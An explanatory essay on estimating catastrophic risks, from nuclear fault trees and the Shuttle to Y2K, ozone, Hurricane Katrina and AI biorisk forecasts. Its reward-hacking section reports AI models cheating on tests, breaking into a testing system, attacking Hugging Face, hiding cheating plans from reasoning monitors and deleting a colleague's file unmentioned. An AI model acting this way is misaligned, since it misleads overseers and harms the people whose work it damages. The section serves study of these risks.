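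Water-cooled reactors of the same general kind have now run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. Four have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in 2011. (The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a very different design.) That is one meltdown per 3,750 reactor-years, slightly above the top of the study's range. But a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting two accidents is fairer. If the rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of two or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 17%.

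The record therefore suggests that the main estimate was too low, but perhaps by only a factor of two or three. The record isn't an exact test, because the study covered American plants of the 1970s and later reactors differ. Fukushima also supports the reviewers' doubts about earthquakes and common-cause failures, since the flood disabled most of the backup power at once.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later followed the reviewers' advice to learn more from operating experience. It had Oak Ridge National Laboratory look for incidents between 1969 and 1979 that could have led to severe core damage. A near miss can reveal a sequence that nobody had imagined or put in a tree.

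### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the January 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to the official report, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25.

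NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' estimate was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was right.

NASA already knew about the faults that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on flights before the Challenger accident, and insulating foam had struck shuttles before a piece of it broke Columbia's wing. In the Challenger investigation, Feynman objected that managers had treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. A longer list of possible failures wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

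### When branches are missing

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a fault tree. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each branch accounted for. Some groups saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw a tree with three named branches removed.

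If people had noticed that branches were missing, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The last column below shows the share that category would then have had, based on the answers of the people who saw the full tree.

| Named branches in the tree | Average share given to "all other problems" | Share if people had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 8% | 8% |
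| Battery, fuel, other engine trouble | 14% | 47% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 23% | 61% |

People moved less than a third of the missing branches' share of failures to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics also failed to account for the missing branches. In another test, people attributed more of the failures to a branch when it was split in two.

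An analyst can therefore change other people's estimates without saying anything false. If a list of AI risks has ten entries for cyberattacks and one for accidents, readers will probably give cyberattacks more weight than if each had a single entry.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

A detailed story can't be more probable than a general event that it includes. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

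The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people often break this rule. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations that year. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

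Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But people also make the mistake when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, who had been a politically active philosophy student, and 85% of them said she was more likely to be "a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement" than "a bank teller".

The invasion gave the analysts a reason why relations might break down, which made a breakdown easier to believe. A scenario for an AI catastrophe can have the same effect. A reader may doubt that AI will cause a week-long power cut in a big city, but find it plausible in a story about a stolen model, a named group of hackers and a neglected control system. Each detail makes the story more convincing but less probable.

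Asking for counts instead of percentages can make people less likely to judge a subset larger than the group that contains it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher answer to the second question. When they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% gave a higher second answer. Counting people probably makes it easier to see that the second group is part of the first.

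Gaps in a list of scenarios tend to make the total estimated probability of disaster too low, while vivid details tend to make the listed scenarios seem too likely. We can't assume the two errors cancel out.

### "Other scenarios" for AI

A 2021 survey asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and divide 100% among the ways it might have happened. Of the 135 people invited, 75 replied. Three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals gaining control of the future. The other two were war and deliberate misuse, and a sixth option covered everything else.

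The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was the highest, at 20%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. About three quarters of them gave at least one scenario 5% or less, but at least one respondent gave each named scenario 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The definition of a catastrophe was broad enough to include cases where people failed to use AI that could have saved them, and respondents may have interpreted it in different ways.

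The car experiment gives some reason to suspect that 20% is too low for "other scenarios", because people tend to underestimate what a list omits. But these researchers already gave that option a larger share than any named scenario, and nobody knows how large it should be.

We can still work out how much an omission would matter. If "other scenarios" account for a share s of the risk, and the named scenarios have a total probability of N, then

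total risk = N ÷ (1 − s).

A forecaster who gives the named scenarios a 5% chance should put the total risk at 6.25% if missing scenarios make up 20% of that total, and at 12.5% if they make up 60%. For the total to be a hundred times the risk from the named scenarios, the missing ones would have to make up 99% of it. Incomplete lists could therefore explain why one estimate is two or three times another, but they can't easily explain why estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more between people who agree about the named scenarios.

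### Separating the writers from the underwriters

*Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors, proposes using stories to make the list longer. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Writing a story about an event can move it from the third group to the second. Without such stories, analysts may assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, an error the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

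The proposed process works as follows:

1. A team of writers produces a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. An agency adds these figures to those for events that have already happened, and publishes the story and the new total.
4. The writers produce another story, and the process repeats.

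The model is US terrorism insurance. In 2024 a government programme gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb packed with radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the amount of explosive, the time of day and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened.

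That precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate how much they would lose but not how likely the attack was. Carpenter and co-authors want underwriters to estimate both. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the likelihood is usually harder to judge than the loss.

Separating the writers from the underwriters should reduce one kind of bias. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to believe in it, while an underwriter can accept that the event would be terrible and still give it a very low probability. But the professional analysts in Istanbul hadn't written the story about Poland, and its details still affected their estimates. An agency could test for this effect by giving one group of underwriters the full story and another only a general description. If the first group gave the higher probability, the agency would know that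 the details had misled some of the underwriters.

The stories may also help people prevent catastrophes. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for a nerve agent that is cheap to make and then spreads it on the New York subway. A developer that monitored such requests could alert the authorities before the attacker reached a laboratory. Carpenter and co-authors therefore want each story to include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster.

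### What the mathematics assumes

The model estimates the yearly cost of each kind of event by multiplying how often it happens by its average damage. For example, with invented figures:

| Event | Status | Events per year | Average damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-assisted fraud | Observed | 0.5 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Attack on a power grid | Imagined | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
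| Engineered pandemic | Imagined | 0.001 | $2 trillion | $2 billion |

Carpenter and co-authors would report a total of $4 billion. Someone who counted only observed events would report $1 billion. They also consider an analyst who has no formal process but detects a share π of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × expected loss from imagined events.

If π is 25%, the shortfall is 0.75 × $3 billion = $2.25 billion.

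This formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' total, not the true risk. If the underwriters had overestimated the frequency of both imagined events tenfold, the true total would be $1.3 billion, and the informal analyst's $1.75 billion would be much closer to it than the underwriters' $4 billion. Carpenter and co-authors discuss overanxious underwriters and argue that sceptical ones could correct an exaggerated story. But when they add errors in the estimated damage to the model, they assume that those errors average out to zero. That assumption would be wrong if most underwriters had learned about AI from the same alarming or reassuring sources.

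The basic model also assumes that disasters arrive at random, at a steady rate, and that one disaster doesn't make another more likely. Carpenter and co-authors accept that this is unrealistic, because a newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid could spread to the financial system. They think the model could allow for such links. The basic model also assumes that people never forget a story once it has been written.

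Very detailed scenarios are also hard for an underwriter to price. An attack on one street corner at 11 a.m. on a given day has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, and adding up the frequencies of thousands of such scenarios would still give far too low a total. The underwriter has to treat each scenario as an example of a wider class, such as radioactive bombs in American cities. Somebody has to decide how wide that class is, which is again the problem of choosing a reference class. Carpenter and co-authors leave open which details an underwriter needs.

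The process also gives no way to tell whether 50 stories cover most of the danger or very little of it, and Carpenter and co-authors warn that the work could make analysts overconfident. Their rule is to keep writing stories as long as the next one should be worth more than it costs to write and price. Applying the rule requires estimating the value of an idea that nobody has had yet.

Publishing the stories could also help attackers. A misaligned AI system might use them to work out which dangers people had prepared for and choose a different one. Carpenter and co-authors suggest keeping some stories private, but acknowledge that this would make it harder for organisations to learn from one another.

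### The state of practice in 2026

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls on developers to use "state of the art" methods to model the largest risks, but it doesn't define those methods. After holding a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that there is no agreement on what the state of the art is. They list open questions without trying to answer them, including how much of the full range of risks a model should cover.

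Rasmussen's team could list most kinds of failure in advance partly because every large release of radioactivity had to begin with melting fuel. AI catastrophes have no single starting event that experts can work backwards from. Jackson and colleagues add that an AI system can fail in ways that hide its errors. A deceptive AI system could deliberately mislead its operators, unlike the stuck valve that misled those at Three Mile Island.

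Jackson and colleagues describe one attempt to adapt the nuclear methods. Analysts go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting with well-known scenarios. They trace each possible harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and give a range of risk levels instead of an exact probability. This systematic search should find dangers that a group of experts wouldn't think of unprompted, but the analysts can still miss any danger that doesn't fit their categories.

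Lewis and colleagues recommended in 1978 that engineers without enough data still draw the trees to find out how an accident could unfold. They also recommended that engineers state the limits of their knowledge and not be pressured to put numbers on everything. AI developers could do the same. They could use a tree to find and strengthen a safeguard whose failure would allow several different disasters, even without knowing how likely each one is.

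## Whether past warnings led to prevention

A tree of possible failures protects people only if someone acts on it, and at Three Mile Island nobody acted in time. Four other warnings help show when people act. Programmers warned that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, chemists warned that spray cans could damage the ozone layer, emergency planners warned that a hurricane would flood New Orleans, and AI researchers warned that AI systems would cheat to score well. For each, we can ask who gave the warning and when, what people did about it, what happened, and what would have happened otherwise. The last question is the hardest because nobody observed the answer.

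### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Programmers had known about the fault for years, but leading American politicians began to address it only in 1996, when Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of its likely effects and urged President Clinton to put someone in charge of the federal response.

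Many organisations were slow to address the Year 2000 computer problem. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that company boards still saw the fault as a technical matter that didn't need their attention. About 120 countries had sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the problem in December 1998, but the American official John Koskinen thought half of them probably weren't sure why they were there. By June 1999, nearly all of the 170 or so countries at the second meeting had begun a serious national effort.

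These details come from the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), which also gives estimates of the cost. The United States spent about $100 billion, and estimates for the whole world ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Britain spent about £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*

Hundreds of computers then malfunctioned, but none of the failures caused serious disruption. Some American health insurance payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a US spy satellite system worked poorly for a time. The total number of failures is unknown because companies had no reason to publicise their own. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many there. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed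 to talk about their problems, as Deseret News reported in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

Sceptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less than the United States and had few problems either. There are several possible explanations:

- Poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong, as The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued.
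- Countries that started late could use software tools and lessons from those that had started early.
- Multinational companies repaired their own systems in the countries where they operated.
- Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, or had staff ready to take over by hand.

The comparison therefore shows how a country that made few repairs fared when others had made many. Similarly, an unvaccinated child whose classmates have all had the measles vaccine will probably stay healthy, but this doesn't show that the vaccine is useless.

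However, part of the predicted danger did not exist. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small computers inside machines such as pumps and lifts) to fail. Tests in late 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The estimate fell because engineers had tested the chips, not because they had repaired them. Forecasters had overestimated the danger itself, rather than underestimated how people would respond to it.

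The Senate committee concluded that the Y2K spending was justified, but it was judging a campaign that it had helped to lead. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* found that no government, company or university had looked into the question since. Ignoring the fault in banking and payroll software would almost certainly have been expensive, but it is much less clear whether the world needed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on fixing it.

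### The preparedness paradox

Preventing a disaster can make the danger look imaginary, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out two accounts of the year 2000 problem. One is that the repairs prevented a disaster, and the other is that there was never much to repair. We would expect a quiet New Year's Day under either account, so the quiet day doesn't show which is right.

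Suppose that in 1999 you thought there was a 50% chance (an invented figure) that the fault could cause serious disruption. How much a quiet outcome should reassure you depends on how likely that outcome was if the danger was real.

| What you observe | Chance of this if the danger was real | Chance of this if it was imaginary | Your new probability that it was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption after thorough repairs | 95% | 100% | 49% |
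| No disruption in a country that relied on other countries' repairs | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| No disruption in a world that made no repairs | 10% | 100% | 9% |

The quiet outcome in the United States should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Italy's experience was better evidence for the sceptics, but not strong enough to settle the matter.

According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, some people came to suspect that programmers had exaggerated the danger of the millennium bug to make money. Such suspicion could make it harder to raise money to prevent the next danger.

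A forecaster who warns of an imaginary danger can always say that preparations prevented it, so claims of successful prevention need separate evidence that the danger was real. Programmers got such evidence for the year 2000 problem when they set a computer's clock forward and saw the program fail.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

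The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but companies around the world kept using them in refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by more than a third. Scientists had expected only a slow, modest loss, because none of their models included the reactions that take place on cloud particles in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter.

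Molina and Rowland had identified that CFCs could destroy ozone 11 years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, but nobody had predicted the hole, which is what alarmed the world. The early warning still helped, because it gave scientists a likely cause to investigate when the hole appeared. In September 1987, while they were still confirming that cause, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and later amendments ended nearly all of it.

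Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting gases and production grew by 3% a year. That world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

The simulation assumes that people would have kept increasing production for decades while the ozone layer disappeared, so it is a warning rather than a forecast. Over 85 years, growth of 3% a year makes production 12 times as high, whereas growth of 1% only slightly more than doubles it. Governments would probably have acted at some point after 1985 even if Molina and Rowland had never published. The benefit of their warning is therefore the harm avoided by acting sooner, which could still have been large because CFCs stay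 in the atmosphere for decades after they are released. The geoscience blog post *It's official* adds that the model leaves out some effects, such as how much the extra CFCs would have warmed the oceans.

Ozone is still the best documented success of the four, because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what more CFCs would have done. Richard Stolarski, a co-author of the simulation, underestimated the response. He told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol to work so well and had been naive about the politics.

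### Hurricane Katrina

Much of New Orleans is below sea level and depends on levees to keep the water out. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for the city and turned away at the last moment. State emergency planners realised how badly prepared they were, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes what followed.

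| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2000 | FEMA doesn't respond to the request |
| October 2001 | FEMA pays a contractor $97,000 to gather information |
| 2002–2003 | Work stops and starts as FEMA runs short of money and moves staff to homeland security |
| July 2004 | About 300 officials work through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam |
| September 2004 | Organisers postpone the next session because FEMA can't find $15,000 for travel |
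| July 2005 | Officials discuss transport for survivors |
| August 29, 2005 | Hurricane Katrina reaches Louisiana |

In the exercise, a slow-moving hurricane flooded New Orleans and killed over 60,000 people. Planners drew up a timetable that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. At the July 2005 session, they judged this part of the plan less than 10% complete. The city had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers. When Katrina came a month later, no level of government had arranged the transport.

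The organisers of Hurricane Pam had decided to plan how to respond to a flood, not how to prevent one, so even a finished plan wouldn't have kept the water out. Senator Susan Collins also said that budget cuts had led them to simulate a less severe storm, as Government Executive reported in *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). The original idea was a storm that breached the levees, as Katrina did, but in the simulation water only flowed over them.

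Rescuers used a method from the exercise's workshops, in which boats and helicopters left people on the nearest high ground and other teams moved them on from there. The Senate's investigators concluded that the exercise had improved the response, but would have improved it much more if it had started earlier.

Madhu Beriwal, who ran the company that organised the exercise, gave it more credit. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), Beriwal noted that in the Hurricane Pam scenario, 36% of people left before the storm and 61,290 died. Before Katrina, 80–90% left, and Louisiana had counted about 1,100 deaths by January 2006, with over 3,000 people still missing. Later death counts for the whole storm stayed below 2,000. Beriwal credited much of the evacuation to accurate weather forecasts and news coverage, but thought the exercise had also influenced officials.

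The higher evacuation rate can't explain most of the difference in deaths. If 85% of people leave instead of 36%, the share who stay falls from 64% to 15%. Assuming that those who stay face the same danger as before, deaths should fall to

61,290 × 15/64 ≈ 14,400.

That is still about 13 times the 1,100 deaths Beriwal reported. Other causes must explain the rest of the gap. They could include rescue work, an overestimate of deaths in the exercise, or the storm itself, since Katrina moved faster than the imaginary hurricane and slower storms push more water ashore. It is also hard to credit Hurricane Pam with much of the evacuation, because FEMA had cut evacuation from the exercise to save money. Officials said other studies had already covered it.

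### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed reward hacking as one of five practical problems for AI researchers. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess might disable its own vision. AI systems of the time hacked their rewards in simple, harmless ways. One system playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

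Ten years later the problem is still common and has become more serious. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models had to break into simulated computer systems while staying within set limits. All five models tried to cheat (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI had made one task impossible by mistake, and the model that attempted it ran code on an outside website to try to break into AISI's own testing system.

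*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several remedies that developers and researchers have tried. Rogero wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

- **Telling models not to cheat.** This helps, but unreliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.
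- **Punishing models when their written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat.** In an experiment at OpenAI, models learned to stop writing about the plan and continued to cheat.
- **Removing the opportunity.** In 2026, OpenAI's models took control of an internal software system during training. The company revoked their access in July, repaired the flaws and carried on. Within days the models found another way to use the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face.
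- **Telling models during training that cheating is allowed.** A model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to break rules, so it is less likely to misbehave in other ways. Researchers have found gaps in this method and don't fully understand why it works.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company gave AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that one agent, which had to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was using and didn't mention it.

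| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But this imprecision is far too small to explain the difference between the best and worst models.

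Small chances of cheating add up across many agents, as they do across many interactions. If each of 100 independent agents has a 0.8% chance of cheating, there is a 55% chance that at least one will, and others may then copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads this way, using programming problems that included a faulty test. Agents could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work.

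In one experiment, catching cheats wasn't enough to stop cheating from spreading among AI agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. When an honest agent gave a warning before the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterward.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

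### Whether reward hacking is hard to fix or easy to tolerate

Reward hacking may have persisted because nobody knows how to stop it, or because companies had little reason to try harder. Until 2026, cheating usually spoiled a test result or a piece of code, which companies could tolerate. It could also help a company by raising its scores. Rogero cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a well-known programming benchmark. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

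The differences between models suggest that developers could have reduced cheating sooner. Google's models cheated at rates ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%, whereas we would expect similar rates across all the leading models if no developer were able to reduce cheating. AISI found that more capable models cheated neither more nor less than others, and concluded that training methods substantially affect cheating.

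OpenAI's recent record supports this too. In June 2026, the testing organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tried on the same tasks. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. By November, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so we can't measure the improvement, but the order of events is consistent with OpenAI trying harder to prevent cheating once it had become embarrassing and expensive.

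However, a low rate of cheating on a test doesn't show that the problem is solved. Developers reward what they can measure, and more capable systems are usually also better at finding ways to score well without doing what developers want. If punishment teaches models to hide their cheating, some of the measured improvement may not be real. The evidence so far suggests that companies tolerated a problem they could have reduced, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate it.

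It is unclear how much the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped prevent reward hacking. The paper gave researchers a shared name for the problem and examples to study, but developers would have discovered it anyway when their models began to cheat. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, went on to lead Anthropic, whose models have also cheated, so understanding the danger early did not enable him to avoid it.

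### Why a few cases can't give a rate

The year 2000 problem and ozone depletion look like successes, while Hurricane Katrina and reward hacking look more like failures. Four cases are too few to estimate how often people avert the dangers they foresee. Even if these were a random sample of all past warnings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

Optimists tend to cite ozone depletion and pessimists tend to cite Hurricane Katrina, so the examples people give are not a random sample of past warnings. Scott Adams's examples of disasters that people had avoided included nuclear war, even though it could still happen.

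The problem is worse because people remember disasters and forget most of the dangers that didn't lead to one. False alarms cause a different error, since a danger that never existed looks like one that people prevented. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 warnings, 300 are about real dangers and 700 are false alarms. People respond to half of each group. A real danger has an 80% chance of causing a disaster if they don't respond and a 40% chance if they do.

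| | People respond | People don't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 150 warnings, 60 disasters | 150 warnings, 120 disasters |
| False alarms | 350 warnings, no disasters | 350 warnings, no disasters |

Three historians could summarise these events very differently:

- One who counts every warning finds that no disaster followed 82% of them.
- One who counts only the warnings that people responded to gets 88%, and may call all of these successes.
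- One who remembers every disaster but only one in 20 of the quiet outcomes gets 19% (41 out of 221).

Comparing the two columns shows that a response halves the risk from a real danger, which none of the earlier figures shows. Disasters followed 12% of the warnings that people responded to and 24% of the others. But this comparison works only because people in the example respond to real dangers and false alarms equally often. If they responded more often to real dangers, responding could seem to cause disasters, just as the AI law in the earlier example appeared to increase the risk.

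A fair study would have to start with a list of warnings that somebody compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every danger in a government's official risk register for certain years. Researchers would then need to:

- follow every warning for the same length of time, including those that people soon forgot
- record what people did, and whether they did it because of the warning
- judge whether the danger was real from evidence other than the outcome, such as failed tests, near misses or places that didn't prepare
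- estimate how likely a disaster was without a response

Researchers would also need a list of disasters to find out how many came without a warning. Hindsight could bias that count, because after almost any disaster someone can find an old document that seems to predict it.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues collected 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. They judged that only a few were, because in most of the others the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled or regulators had never acted. This suggests that people are too quick to call a warning a false alarm. It doesn't show what share of all warnings are false, because the study only included cases that had already been called false alarms.

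### What separated the successes from the failures

An earlier warning didn't lead to a better result in these four cases. Politicians took up the year 2000 problem about four years before the deadline. The planners in Louisiana had almost six years between their first meeting and Katrina, and AI developers have had ten years since 2016.

The successes also cost no less than the failures. The world spent over $300 billion on the year 2000 problem. Before Hurricane Katrina, officials in Louisiana postponed a meeting for lack of $15,000, and by early 2006 the estimated losses from the storm had reached $80 billion.

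Other conditions, some of them close to those on Schubert's list, fit the results better.

| | Year 2000 problem | Ozone | New Orleans flood | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know when they had to act? | Yes, to the day | Roughly, once they had found the hole | No | No |
| Did they have a fix that they could check? | Yes | Yes, other chemicals and measurements of the air | Partly | Partly |
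| Did those who had to pay have a strong reason to? | Yes, their own computers would fail | Yes, once the treaty bound them | Not strong enough | Not until recently |
| Was it clear who had to act? | Yes, each organisation | Yes, governments and a few large producers | No, the city, state and federal governments shared the task | Yes, each developer |

Reward hacking meets the last condition, so knowing who is responsible isn't enough. The first three conditions separate the two successes from the two failures, but with only four cases, that could easily be luck. If ten conditions had nothing to do with success, and each was equally likely to be present or absent in every case, there would be a 48% chance that at least one of them matched the results perfectly (1 − (15/16)¹⁰).

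We can be more confident that a condition helped or hindered prevention if records show how it affected what people did. Senate investigators traced the unfinished bus plan in New Orleans to years of delays and a lack of money. For the year 2000 problem, letters from the Senate committee helped move responsibility from technical staff to senior managers, who could pay for repairs and had a deadline. We have weaker evidence about what affected the response to reward hacking, because outsiders know little about how AI companies decide which problems to fix first.

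## AI and biological weapons: a danger identified early

Researchers warned that AI could help people make biological weapons before anyone was known to have caused an epidemic that way. They have since estimated the risk with and without safeguards, measured how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, and recorded what forecasters expected them to find. Governments and companies have also had time to respond, so this case is the best documented test of whether identifying an AI danger early helps prevent it.

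### What the experts predicted

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute's 2022 tournament had set the threshold for a catastrophe at a tenth of humanity, about 8,000 times as many deaths.

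Participants also made forecasts conditional on several AI abilities and precautions. The last column below shows what each yearly figure would come to over ten years if it stayed the same.

| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
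| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the precautions remove 0.85 points, or about nine tenths of the increase. The experts therefore thought that AI could make an epidemic several times as likely, and that people already knew how to prevent most of the increase.

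The experts estimated a slightly lower risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%) than if it did well on a test (1.5%), even though the first seems far more dangerous. Some may have thought that an AI system as good as top virologists would also help skilled attackers. But with only 46 experts, the difference could easily be chance, and it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers.

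Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Someone who held the median views must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of passing the test by early 2026, because with a 1.5% risk if it passed, any higher chance would put the overall risk above 0.3% (0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 20%).

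Taken literally, the first group's answers mean that the median expert should have raised the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% on hearing the result. A later survey gives some reason to doubt that people react so strongly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the institute's survey of 77 forecasters after August 2025, when AI had already passed the test. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different and AI companies had added safeguards in the meantime, so we can't be sure that the first group overestimated how much the news would change their minds. The forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the 77 giving 0.005% or less and a quarter giving 1% or more.

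### Righetti's model

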